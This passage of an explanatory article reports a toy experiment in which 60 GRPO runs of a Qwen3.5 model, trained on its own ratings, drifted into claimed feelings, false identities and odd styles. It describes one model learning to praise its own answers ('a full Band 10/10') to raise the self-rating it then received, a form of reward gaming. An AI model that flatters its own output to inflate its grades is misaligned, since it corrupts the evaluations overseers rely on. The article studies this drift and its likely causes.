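All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but each ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed humanlike feelings, some wrote about bliss or love for the universe, one type sounded like a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5. After training, the identities the models claimed included Llama-3, a model made by Meta, and the Guardian Angel of China.

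One model learned to praise its own work in its answers, including by claiming that they deserved "a full Band 10/10". The model that rated the answers read this praise just before giving its rating. This closely resembles Eurisko's H59, the rule that wrote itself into the credit record.

GRPO may have helped small quirks grow. The untrained model already rated itself highly, giving a 9 in 42 of the 71 cases where it answered the grading prompt with a single number. But if half of the 16 answers to a prompt receive a 9 and the other half an 8, GRPO gives them scores of +1 and −1, just as if the ratings had been 9 and 0. A slight preference for one style can therefore push training as hard as a strong one. The updated model then rates the next answers, so the preference may grow. This could explain why chance differences between runs led to such different models, but the experiment doesn't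 isolate the cause.

Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project and did not test most design choices separately. The claims about feelings are especially hard to interpret because many of the trained models tended to answer yes to any question. Comparing these runs with others that used random rewards would also help, since some of the variation might appear without any self-assessment.

The model also lacked the tools that make central control attractive, since it couldn't inspect its parameters, compare itself with a saved version or undo an update. A more capable AI with those tools might have noticed the drift and reversed it. Zhong found that each trained model's answers to different questions were largely consistent. The models had drifted in many directions, but none had visibly split into rival parts.
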